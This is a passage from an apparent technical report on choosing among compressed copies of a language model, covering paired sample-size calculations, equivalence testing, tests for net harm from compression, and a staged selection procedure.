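Here δ is the gap, 0.02. The constants set a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If each model answers its own set of questions, σ² is the sum of the two variances, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.68 × 0.32. If both answer the same questions, σ² is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, minus δ².

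| Design | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions | 8,400 for each model |
| Same questions, models disagree on 20% | 3,920 |
| Same questions, models disagree on 10% | 1,950 |
| Same questions, models disagree on 5% | 970 |

Compressed copies of one model usually agree on most questions, so pairing their answers greatly reduces the number of questions needed to compare them. The reduction is smaller for written solutions, where the copies disagree more often. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same 1,000 GSM8K questions. Their average accuracies were 74.28 and 73.70 percent, but they disagreed on 17.7 percent of questions. At that rate, a 1,000-question test can reliably detect only gaps of about 3.7 points or more.

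The choice of calibration data adds to the uncertainty. Singh repeated the comparison with five different calibration samples, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, which method did better depended on the sample. This matters to a researcher comparing methods, but an engineer choosing between two finished files only needs to test those files.

To claim that two models are equally good, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference lies inside it. Failing to find a difference isn't enough. For a margin of 2 points and a typical number of flips, Singh's tables give 1,184 questions for GSM8K and 2,164 for MMLU. Those numbers are too low for the stated 80 percent chance of success. The formula gives each of two one-sided tests an 80 percent chance of passing, so both pass only about 60 percent of the time, even if the models are equally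 accurate. An 80 percent chance of passing both takes about 1,640 questions on GSM8K and 3,000 on MMLU.

Kübler and colleagues offer a simple test of whether a compressed copy is worse than its original. The test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If compression did no net harm, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either model. Suppose the original is right on 60 of them and the copy is right on the other 40. With no net harm, a result at least this bad for the copy would occur only 2.8 percent of the time, so the copy is probably worse.

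Questions that almost never flip use compute but add little information. Kübler and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half and kept most of the flips by leaving out the questions least likely to flip. Scores on the shorter test aren't comparable with ordinary MMLU-Pro scores, but it can still show whether a compressed copy has become worse.

### A selection procedure

The evidence supports shortening the list with measures that need little compute, then making the final choice with more compute-intensive ones. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure below, but experiments support the individual steps.

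1. **Discard broken models by perplexity.** Measure every copy on the same text with the same settings, and remove those that are far worse than others of similar size. Nikolić and colleagues' results suggest that KL divergence would do this job about equally well. No cutoff works for every model, so the filter should be loose, especially after layer removal. In one of Kim and colleagues' settings, a model with a perplexity of 61.3 was more accurate than one with 27.6.

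2. **Compare the remaining copies on the task itself.** For multiple-choice tasks, this can simply be accuracy, since scoring the options requires no generated text. The task likelihood margin also works with listed options, but it didn't reliably pick the best of its own candidates. For written reasoning, one option is the loss on worked solutions, counting the chain of thought and not just the final answer. That evidence is mixed, so it is safer to keep several finalists than to trust a small difference. If the engineer plans to retrain the chosen model, a brief retraining run should come before this comparison.

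3. **Have the finalists generate answers to new questions.** These should be questions that played no part in calibration or in the earlier steps. All the finalists should answer the same ones, under the settings that users will have, and the engineer should keep every result so that a paired test is possible. A pilot run of a few hundred questions shows how often the models disagree, and therefore how many questions the full test needs.

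The engineer should also read some of the generated answers, because measured accuracy can depend heavily on how final answers are extracted. When Singh changed only the extraction rule for one model's GSM8K solutions, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. The engineer should count unfinished solutions separately, because a model that loops needs a different fix from one that makes arithmetic mistakes.

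Suppose an engineer starts with 30 compressed copies of a model and needs 2,000 questions for the final test. Testing all 30 copies would take 60,000 written solutions, while testing only three finalists would take 6,000. If the finalists' scores are too close to show which is most accurate, the engineer can choose the smallest or fastest.
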